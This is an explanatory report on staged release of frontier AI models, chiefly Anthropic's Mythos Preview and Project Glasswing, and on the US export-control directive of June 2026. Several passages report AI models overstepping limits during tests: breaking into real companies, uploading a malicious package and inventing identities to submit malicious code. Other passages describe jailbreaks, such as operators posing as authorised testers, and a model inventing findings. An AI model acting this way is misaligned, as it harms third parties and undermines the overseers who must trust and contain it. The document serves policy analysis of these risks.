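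Checking reported vulnerabilities can be a lot of work, as it was for curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were undecided. These results suggest that findings can be much less reliable when Anthropic's outside firms haven't reviewed them. They are consistent with the firms confirming 94% of findings as real, because that figure covers only the findings they reviewed.

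KIberblick adds that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many from all sources. Those flaws are no longer under embargo, so attackers can read about them as soon as the maintainers do.

Outsiders still can't inspect most of Anthropic's findings. In a short post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called this "a big problem" and found something "fishy" in how few flaws had been patched. Yet publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from the full description, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm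 that the text hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic had the finding when the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

### Could public models already find the same flaws?

If attackers could have found the same flaws with a public model, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less of an advantage than Anthropic thought. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released to the public in February, give him some support. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code with little prompting.

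There has been little direct testing. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a critical briefing for company boards, describes an experiment in which two open-weight models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75. Two of the findings matched flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The experiment tested only finding flaws, not exploiting them, and two matches are too few to show how often the cheaper models would succeed. A fairer test would give each model the same large body of code, with no hint about where to look, and count false alarms.

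Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and exploit flaws less effectively than Mythos Preview. The claim about exploits has better outside support. XBOW, a company that automates test attacks, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" in its test of web exploits. Mythos Preview also did best on two academic tests of exploit writing, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

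The head start was probably larger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Defenders mostly used the model to find and repair flaws, and they could have done some of that with Opus 4.6 in February. Glasswing may have helped them as much by providing credits and convincing managers the work was urgent as by giving them a better model.

### How long the lead lasted

The UK AI Security Institute has tested several models on the same simulated attack, "The Last Ones". The model starts with no passwords inside a company network of about 20 machines. It has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The Decoder reports that this takes 32 steps and that the institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack.

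| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | AISI reports that GPT-5.5, already on general release, completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards |
| 23 July | 107 | AISI and its US counterpart report that Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs |
| 27 July | 111 | Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is due to have published its weights |
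| 22 September | 168 | The best window in Landolt and colleagues' game would end |

In further tests by May, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models reliably, because GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the newer Mythos Preview's from about 26% to 88%. On the institute's hardest short exercises, the models were about equal, at 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

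By this measure, Anthropic's lead over other developers lasted about three weeks. The defenders' lead over attackers lasted longer, because OpenAI could filter requests to GPT-5.5 and close accounts. Moonshot cannot do either for downloaded copies of Kimi K3, and *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than the leading American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its choice. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

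Even so, an attacker may not need a reliable model. In March the UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full attempt at a similar simulated attack cost about £65 with the best public model of the time. If Kimi K3 costs about the same to run, ten attempts would cost about £650. The networks in AISI's tests have no defenders, but a real company might notice the nine failures, since the centre also found that attacks by current models are fairly easy to detect.

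### Comparing the lead with the time needed to patch

Whether the lead was long enough for a particular flaw depended on when its maintainer heard about it. Suppose a maintainer received a report on 7 April and released a patch two weeks later. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. At that pace, a company would install the patch around the beginning of June, after GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack but several weeks before Kimi K3 did.

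Most open-source maintainers heard about the flaws in their software much later. In early September, VulnCheck counted about 2,300 flaws in Anthropic's register that the company had reported or maintainers had fixed. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087. If the register was complete in September, more than half of the reports went out at least four and a half months after the launch. Kimi K3 was already available by then, so the head start had ended before maintainers began work on those flaws.

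Counting from the announcement, the formal model's 168 days ended on 22 September. Six weeks later, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. But Landolt and colleagues didn't claim to predict a date, and the defender in their model starts work on the flaws in the first week. In practice, a flaw could wait months for someone to check and report it. A longer window helps with that delay only if the queue is getting shorter.

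These dates are only a rough guide to when attackers caught up. AISI's exercise tests whether a model can move through a weakly protected network, while Glasswing's purpose was to find unknown flaws in software such as Firefox and Linux. The July comparison also ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so it overstates what an ordinary customer could do with them. A few outsiders also used Mythos Preview without authorisation before any rival model matched it.

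Another approach is to count attacks. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities that it could trace to Anthropic, and evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. But attackers never use most published flaws, and a successful programme would also produce a low number. The count leaves out flaws that partners fixed without crediting Anthropic. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

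The count of patches also leaves out the delay Willis described between a fix upstream and its arrival on devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it, and Anthropic's dashboard counts such a flaw as patched even if many devices are still waiting for their manufacturers to release an update.

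### Adding people instead of months

Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed. At the average rate since May, patching them all would take almost four years. It could take less time, because some of the reports are wrong and others describe flaws too minor to fix. But even then, one developer could not plausibly delay a release long enough for maintainers to finish. Anthropic seems to have expected something like this, since it wrote in April that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months.

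In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so other projects can copy it, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. The credits are again for using Claude, which can help write patches, but a neglected project also needs people to take responsibility for it.

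Other companies have offered staff. On 28 May, Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers to find flaws in open-source software and supply tested patches. The security company Chainguard committed 100 engineers and $50 million, and wants to become a "maintainer of last resort" for projects nobody else looks after. As Hellekson explains, a company that finds a flaw in a commercial product can ask the vendor to fix it, but some important open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers or none at all, and in those cases "there's no one you can call".

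## Where has staged release of AI failed to contain misuse?

The head start from staged release lasts only while attackers lack the capability, and outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used it to build simple websites. Anthropic had lost control of who used its model, but nobody has shown that this harmed anyone. Customers also use AI products to deceive or rob people while the developer keeps full control of its servers. Even documented harm doesn't prove that staging was a mistake, since releasing the model to everyone might have been worse.

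### Access leaked through a recipient

In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply to download the weights of its language model LLaMA. Someone posted the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* describes this as the first time a major technology company's confidential model had leaked to the public.

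Meta had checked who the applicants were, but it gave them the file, so one careless or dishonest recipient was enough.

U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta that June and listed what people had done with LLaMA so far. Some had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on it, Alpaca, and taken it down after it gave false and troubling answers. Meta had intended LLaMA for academics, though, so we can learn little about the leak from Alpaca. The senators also pointed out that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. A fraudster could have used the model this way, but the senators named no victim. As with GPT-2, nobody could monitor what people did with their copies, so the short list is weak evidence that there was little misuse.

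Releasing LLaMA to everyone immediately would have had nearly the same result, since the restriction held for only a week. Withholding it entirely would have prevented the leak, but in July 2023 Meta published a stronger successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. If Meta would have done so anyway, the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an interface or on Meta's own machines. That would have kept the model file at Meta, though researchers would have had less freedom to study the model's internals.

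Anthropic kept Mythos Preview as a hosted model, but access to it leaked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly for two weeks. At least one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group got in through a contractor's environment. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

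The group reportedly avoided hacking, and The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that this was partly to escape detection. If so, Anthropic's monitoring may have discouraged the most dangerous uses even though it apparently hadn't stopped the group in two weeks. But these reports are all based on Bloomberg's, which relied on an unnamed person and material from the group. Screenshots and a live demonstration can prove that people had access, but not what else they did with it. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had ended the access or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

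*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is plausible, and vulnerability embargoes leak for the same reason. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model because a random forum had gotten access to it, but he offers no other evidence.

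This leak is a poor argument for immediate release, which would have given Mythos Preview to everyone, including people with worse intentions. Full withholding might not have kept the group out either. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the contractor's security mattered more than the number of partners.

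### A rival released without stages

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It ran the model on its own servers, admitted people gradually from a waiting list, and filtered requests for sexual or violent images. By July the waiting list was so long that OpenAI promised to invite a million people from it.

On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home computer. Its licence prohibited harmful uses and its software included a filter for sexual images, but a determined user could get around both. Five weeks later OpenAI dropped its waiting list. It said that early use had helped it improve its filters. That may well be true, but by then the waiting list was also preventing very little misuse.

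OpenAI kept control of DALL-E 2. But Stability AI, like the students who rebuilt GPT-2, decided for itself when the public was ready, and its decision determined when the capability became available.

The harm that followed Stable Diffusion's release is much better documented than in LLaMA's case. The two senators wrote that people had used the model to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic fakes of real people. They also cited a figure of 96%, which comes from an article about a 2019 count of deepfake videos, most of them pornographic. Stable Diffusion did not exist then, so the figure can't measure its effect, but it shows that pornographic fakes were a known problem before anyone could make them at home from a written description.

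The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, provided stronger evidence in October 2023. It found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity said offenders could legally download everything they needed to make such images.

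OpenAI could have done little to prevent the misuse of Stable Diffusion by changing its own release schedule. If it had opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in April with the same filters, people who wanted images those filters blocked would still have preferred Stable Diffusion. If it had withheld DALL-E 2, Stability AI could still have published its model. Offering Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service would probably have prevented more harm than either change, at least until another developer published a similar model.

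The four and a half months between the two releases were also too short for society to adapt much. In May 2025, almost three years after the public got the tool, the US Congress made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

### Misuse during an early stage

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs released a test version of a service that let users upload a short recording of someone's speech and have a copy of that voice read any text. Within about a week, people on 4chan were sharing clips in which celebrities seemed to make racist and violent remarks.

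ElevenLabs still controlled its model, which gave it options Meta did not have with LLaMA. It said it could trace any recording to the account that had made it, and it quickly limited voice copying to paying customers. The fee did not deter everyone. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs and that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account after the calls had gone out.

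The calls were indisputably deceptive, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind them $6 million. A jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges. Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the calls.

Almost anyone could join the ElevenLabs beta and copy almost anyone's voice, so it was closer to an immediate release than to a test of vetted access. The beta did show ElevenLabs that users would make celebrities' voices read out abuse, which a trial with trusted partners would probably have missed, but the people whose voices were copied had not agreed to take part.

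OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. It developed the model in late 2022 but didn't describe it publicly until March 2024, when a small group of partners was testing it. Partners had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also suggested how others should prepare, such as by having banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. A year later the model was still in limited preview.

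There seems to be no public record of anyone using OpenAI's Voice Engine for fraud. Full withholding would have achieved the same, but it would have denied the tool to people with a good use for it. Doctors at one partner, for example, used it to give a young patient back a version of the voice she had lost to a brain tumour. Neither staged release nor full withholding could do much for a bank whose customers faced voice fraud, because ElevenLabs and others were selling similar tools throughout.

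### Safeguards failed after general release

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding assistant, which was already on general release. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

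The group broke into a small number of its targets. It mostly used ordinary open-source software, and people had to check the model's findings because it sometimes exaggerated or invented them. The break-ins harmed real organisations, though a state's spies might have got into some of them without AI. The clearest change was that a few people could attempt more at once.

By September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The cases in that report run from December 2025 to August 2026 and include the following:

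| Who used Claude | What they did |
|---|---|
| A group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations, copied mail from at least eight, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and the data of about 200 client organisations from another company |
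| A China-based app studio | Ran dating apps on which at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with AI personas posing as humans, within two weeks |

Each conversation on the dating apps looked like ordinary role play, with no sign that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to a human.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or the Mythos-class models. The documented hacking operations all used weaker models that anyone could buy. Anthropic also thinks that AI's help across a whole attack, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, is more dangerous than its ability to write exploits. This complicates the case for staging the release of Mythos Preview, which was based on the model's skill with flaws and exploits. Restricting such models may prevent more serious attacks, but much of the documented harm came from abilities that developers had already released.

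Vetting might have stopped some of this misuse. The spies of 2025 claimed to be doing authorised testing, and Anthropic now asks for evidence of such work before it relaxes the relevant filters. Withholding the coding assistant from everyone would have stopped the spies more reliably, but it would have taken a useful tool from a very large number of programmers to prevent a few break-ins. A cyber vetting programme would have had no effect on the dating studio, which needed no special permission.

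A general release can also shorten the head start for a later, restricted model, because other developers can distill the released model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have done this covertly with Claude, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities even when few of the copied answers dealt with dangerous subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over.

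That same July, Moonshot published Kimi K3, the open-weight model that later completed the UK institute's simulated attack. How much Claude's answers contributed to Kimi K3 is unknown, and the accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. But Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which suggests that restricting access protected those two models from direct copying.

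Safeguards that fail in a test can also cause disruption. Before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Amazon's researchers had coaxed a Mythos-class model into describing restricted attack methods, and its chief executive had raised this with the Treasury Secretary, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which credits Fortune. The US government then ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

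This weakness has no known victims. The documented harm came from the suspension of the models, which affected customers, including security teams that had just begun to use them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration. Because the models were hosted, Anthropic could withdraw them within hours, but it had no quick way to withdraw them only from the people the government was worried about.

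### Have vetted users misused their access?

There appears to be no documented case since April 2026 of a vetted user deliberately using a restricted model against someone. The closest case is the group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April, but its members used a contractor's access and had not been vetted themselves.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic's findings cover only what its own staff detected up to August, and some approved organisations are exempt from having their records kept. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), apparently its latest such report, dates from February, before the company launched Daybreak. There were also few vetted users. Even if Anthropic would have noticed any misuse by its roughly 200 partners and saw none, the true rate over such a period could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, there would be 1,500 cases if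 Anthropic eventually admitted 100,000 organisations.

Stolen access is probably a greater risk than dishonest applicants. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key to a vetted account could be worse, because it might come with fewer safeguards. OpenAI sensibly requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved internet addresses, but this doesn't help if the intruder is already inside the customer's network.

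Authorised testers have also caused real damage without intending to. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets. The testing company Irregular had accidentally left a route to the internet open, while Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was none. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

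Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. It found the incidents only after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then there was another case, from a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model invented identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic judged this behaviour severe, according to *Mythos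 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

Anyone who receives a model without safeguards must be both honest and able to contain it. Anthropic's published requirements for vetted access barely address containment. Immediate release would have given more such models to people with less experience containing them. Full withholding would not have prevented the break-ins either, because a developer has to test a model's hacking ability before deciding whether to release it.

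## What does the developer gain and lose, and should it judge readiness?

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to hold back, who gets access and when to release it. They know the most about their own models, but they also have money and reputation at stake, so they may wait for a longer or shorter time than is best for everyone else.

### The developer's account

A small first release gives the developer evidence about how the model behaves on real systems and time to finish its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before Fable 5 came out, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

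The developer also gains commercially. Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies, and a company that builds its security work around a model may keep paying for it. Anthropic can also sell some of the restricted capability through its code-scanning service. But it doesn't charge extra for the restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both models, $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes.

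A narrow release probably also reduces the developer's legal risk, because the developer has fewer users and can bind them by contract. But if someone used the model in an attack after general release, the victim's lawyers could cite the developer's public warning as evidence that it had known the danger.

But the developer gives up revenue from everyone it keeps waiting, and some of them will go to a rival. Safeguards that allow an earlier general release also have drawbacks. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cautious filters to frustrate users, and it says its data-retention rule carries "real costs" with customers.

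The developer also reveals to the world what it has. Within three weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview, intruders were using the model and Anthropic was in a dispute with the White House over who else could have it. India's finance minister called a meeting about the threat to the country's banks.

### Why the developer may wait too little or too long

An AI developer, like the software vendor in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, bears only part of the harm to others. That alone would lead it to release too early, but it also receives only part of the benefits.

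Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first month of delay prevents $100 million of harm, and each later month prevents $10 million less than the one before, as rivals catch up. Each month of delay also costs society $55 million in useful work the model would have done. The developer would have received a fifth of that, or $11 million.

| Who decides | Cost of a month's delay to the decider | Share of the harm it bears | Best delay |
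|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's gains and losses | $55 million | All of it | 5 months |
| A developer that expects little blame | $11 million | 15% | 3 months |
| A developer that expects a lot of blame | $11 million | 40% | 8 months |

The developer releases too early if it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the benefits, and too late if it bears a larger share. Competition pushes it to release early, since a rival may take its customers if it waits. Fear of blame pushes it to delay, because investigators may be able to trace a break-in to the model the attackers used, but nobody can easily show that a break-in happened because the victim was denied access to a model.

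A developer also loses less by waiting if it lacks the computing power to serve the public anyway. In April 2026 some US officials believed that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic denied this, but The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the company was considering a large fundraising round, partly to secure the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. If the officials were right, Anthropic was losing less by waiting than it appeared to.

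### Were the warnings marketing?

When a developer warns that its product is dangerously capable, it also advertises the product. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* mentions accusations that Anthropic overhypes a technology it sells in close competition with OpenAI. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey make a more general version of the charge in *Sovereign by necessity?*. AI companies carry heavy debts relative to their income, and none has a technical lead that others can't overtake, so they all need to keep investors and customers interested. Woodward and Rogoyski think some of the companies' announcements about danger could be classed as "fear, uncertainty and doubt", the old sales tactic of frightening customers.

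The publicity motive is real, but the capability was real too. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model found. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos by April, and Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that other agencies were testing it too. The government had little reason to go along with Anthropic's publicity while the two were in open dispute.

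The charge is stronger when it is about the size of Anthropic's lead, since the institute reported about three weeks later that GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack. Buyers care about such a lead, and a developer can easily overstate it without inventing any danger. But Anthropic had said from the start that others would soon catch up, which an advertiser would be unlikely to stress.

### The White House objects to more partners

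In late April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations to Mythos Preview, for a total of about 120, and that the White House opposed this. Officials, speaking anonymously, said that more users meant more chances of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, among those who believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. New supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add capacity.

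Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government. The worry about misuse was reasonable, because Anthropic had just lost control of access through a contractor. On 2 June it nevertheless extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, more than twice the number the White House had reportedly rejected.

The worry about computing power concerned the government's own priority for access, not whether the 70 organisations were ready.

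The government also had an interest in what Mythos finds. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a *Financial Times* report from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". An agency that breaks into foreign systems can lose a way in whenever a defender fixes a flaw. The exploit used in the WannaCry attack came from the NSA. There is no evidence that this interest influenced the objection in April, but a government that uses the capability to attack isn't a neutral judge of which defenders should have it.

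### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing advanced models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from others, so it switched off both models for everyone.

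According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers whose findings prompted the directive had asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had bypassed its filters only for harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution.

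This account comes from the company under investigation. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions another reported concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If officials had evidence of that, the directive would be easier to understand, but they have not published any.

The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on rules for emerging technologies and for goods that foreign military intelligence might use. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, but the letter covered the model itself and treated using it over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. Congress was considering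 a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical tests the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act, and what would have to change for the models to return. A developer that sets no pass mark for its own releases faces much the same questions.

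S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every developer. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but no developer claims that its safeguards are impossible to get around.

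The directive also did not closely match the level of danger. The public lost a model with strong filters, but the directive did not mention Mythos Preview, an older model with fewer filters. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some Glasswing partners, apparently including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, could still use the older model.

### How access came back

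| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | Anyone | The listed US organisations, with others under discussion |

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. A source quoted in ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) said that more than 100 companies and institutions were on the list.

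The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic says government testers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extremely strong, which makes it harder to see what safety problem the eighteen days solved.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping write a voluntary industry standard.

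The law no longer required a licence for anyone, yet Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. A company that has been shut down once without warning might well ask permission even when it doesn't have to.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a directive. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their details with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

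In July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use both companies' newest models. Constantin (2026) says in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, and an official denied that it approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because the government can leave the release to the company and still decide who is on the list.

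The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for "trusted partner" status under rules they could not see. Anthropic now publishes entry requirements for the lower tiers of its own programme, so in this respect it has become more open than the government.

### Those left waiting

In the spring, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Project Glasswing. In June, after the directive, it learned that it could not have access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA finally got Mythos 5 in September, after negotiations by Brussels. Moonshot had been due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a weaker model that anyone could use for attacks, about six weeks earlier. ENISA, which advises 27 countries on defence, had therefore waited longer for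 its model than attackers had for Kimi K3.

India waited even longer, and its case shows that a recipient can have good reasons to doubt whether the developer is ready. Its finance minister told banks in April to prepare for attacks using Mythos, but the national cyber response team, CERT-In, was only starting small trials of the model in November. CERT-In itself chose to keep the trials small because it did not want to expose sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. It had also recently disclosed that AI agents had broken into Indian companies' data, and *The Indian Express* reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

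Small firms and volunteer maintainers have no ministry to negotiate for them. They often hear about flaws late, as smaller cloud providers did with Meltdown and Spectre. Price also matters more to them. At Anthropic's November prices, a scan that reads 50 million tokens and writes five million would cost $600. A bank could easily afford that, but an unpaid maintainer might need credits. There is little evidence of how many small organisations have applied for vetted access and failed.

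Their case is strongest when they maintain software that no partner looks after, and weaker when they lack basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski, who otherwise worry about dependence on foreign models, accept that the danger lies mostly in the future. The AI-run attacks seen so far have exploited unpatched machines, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. A water company with those problems would gain more from fixing them than from access to Mythos.

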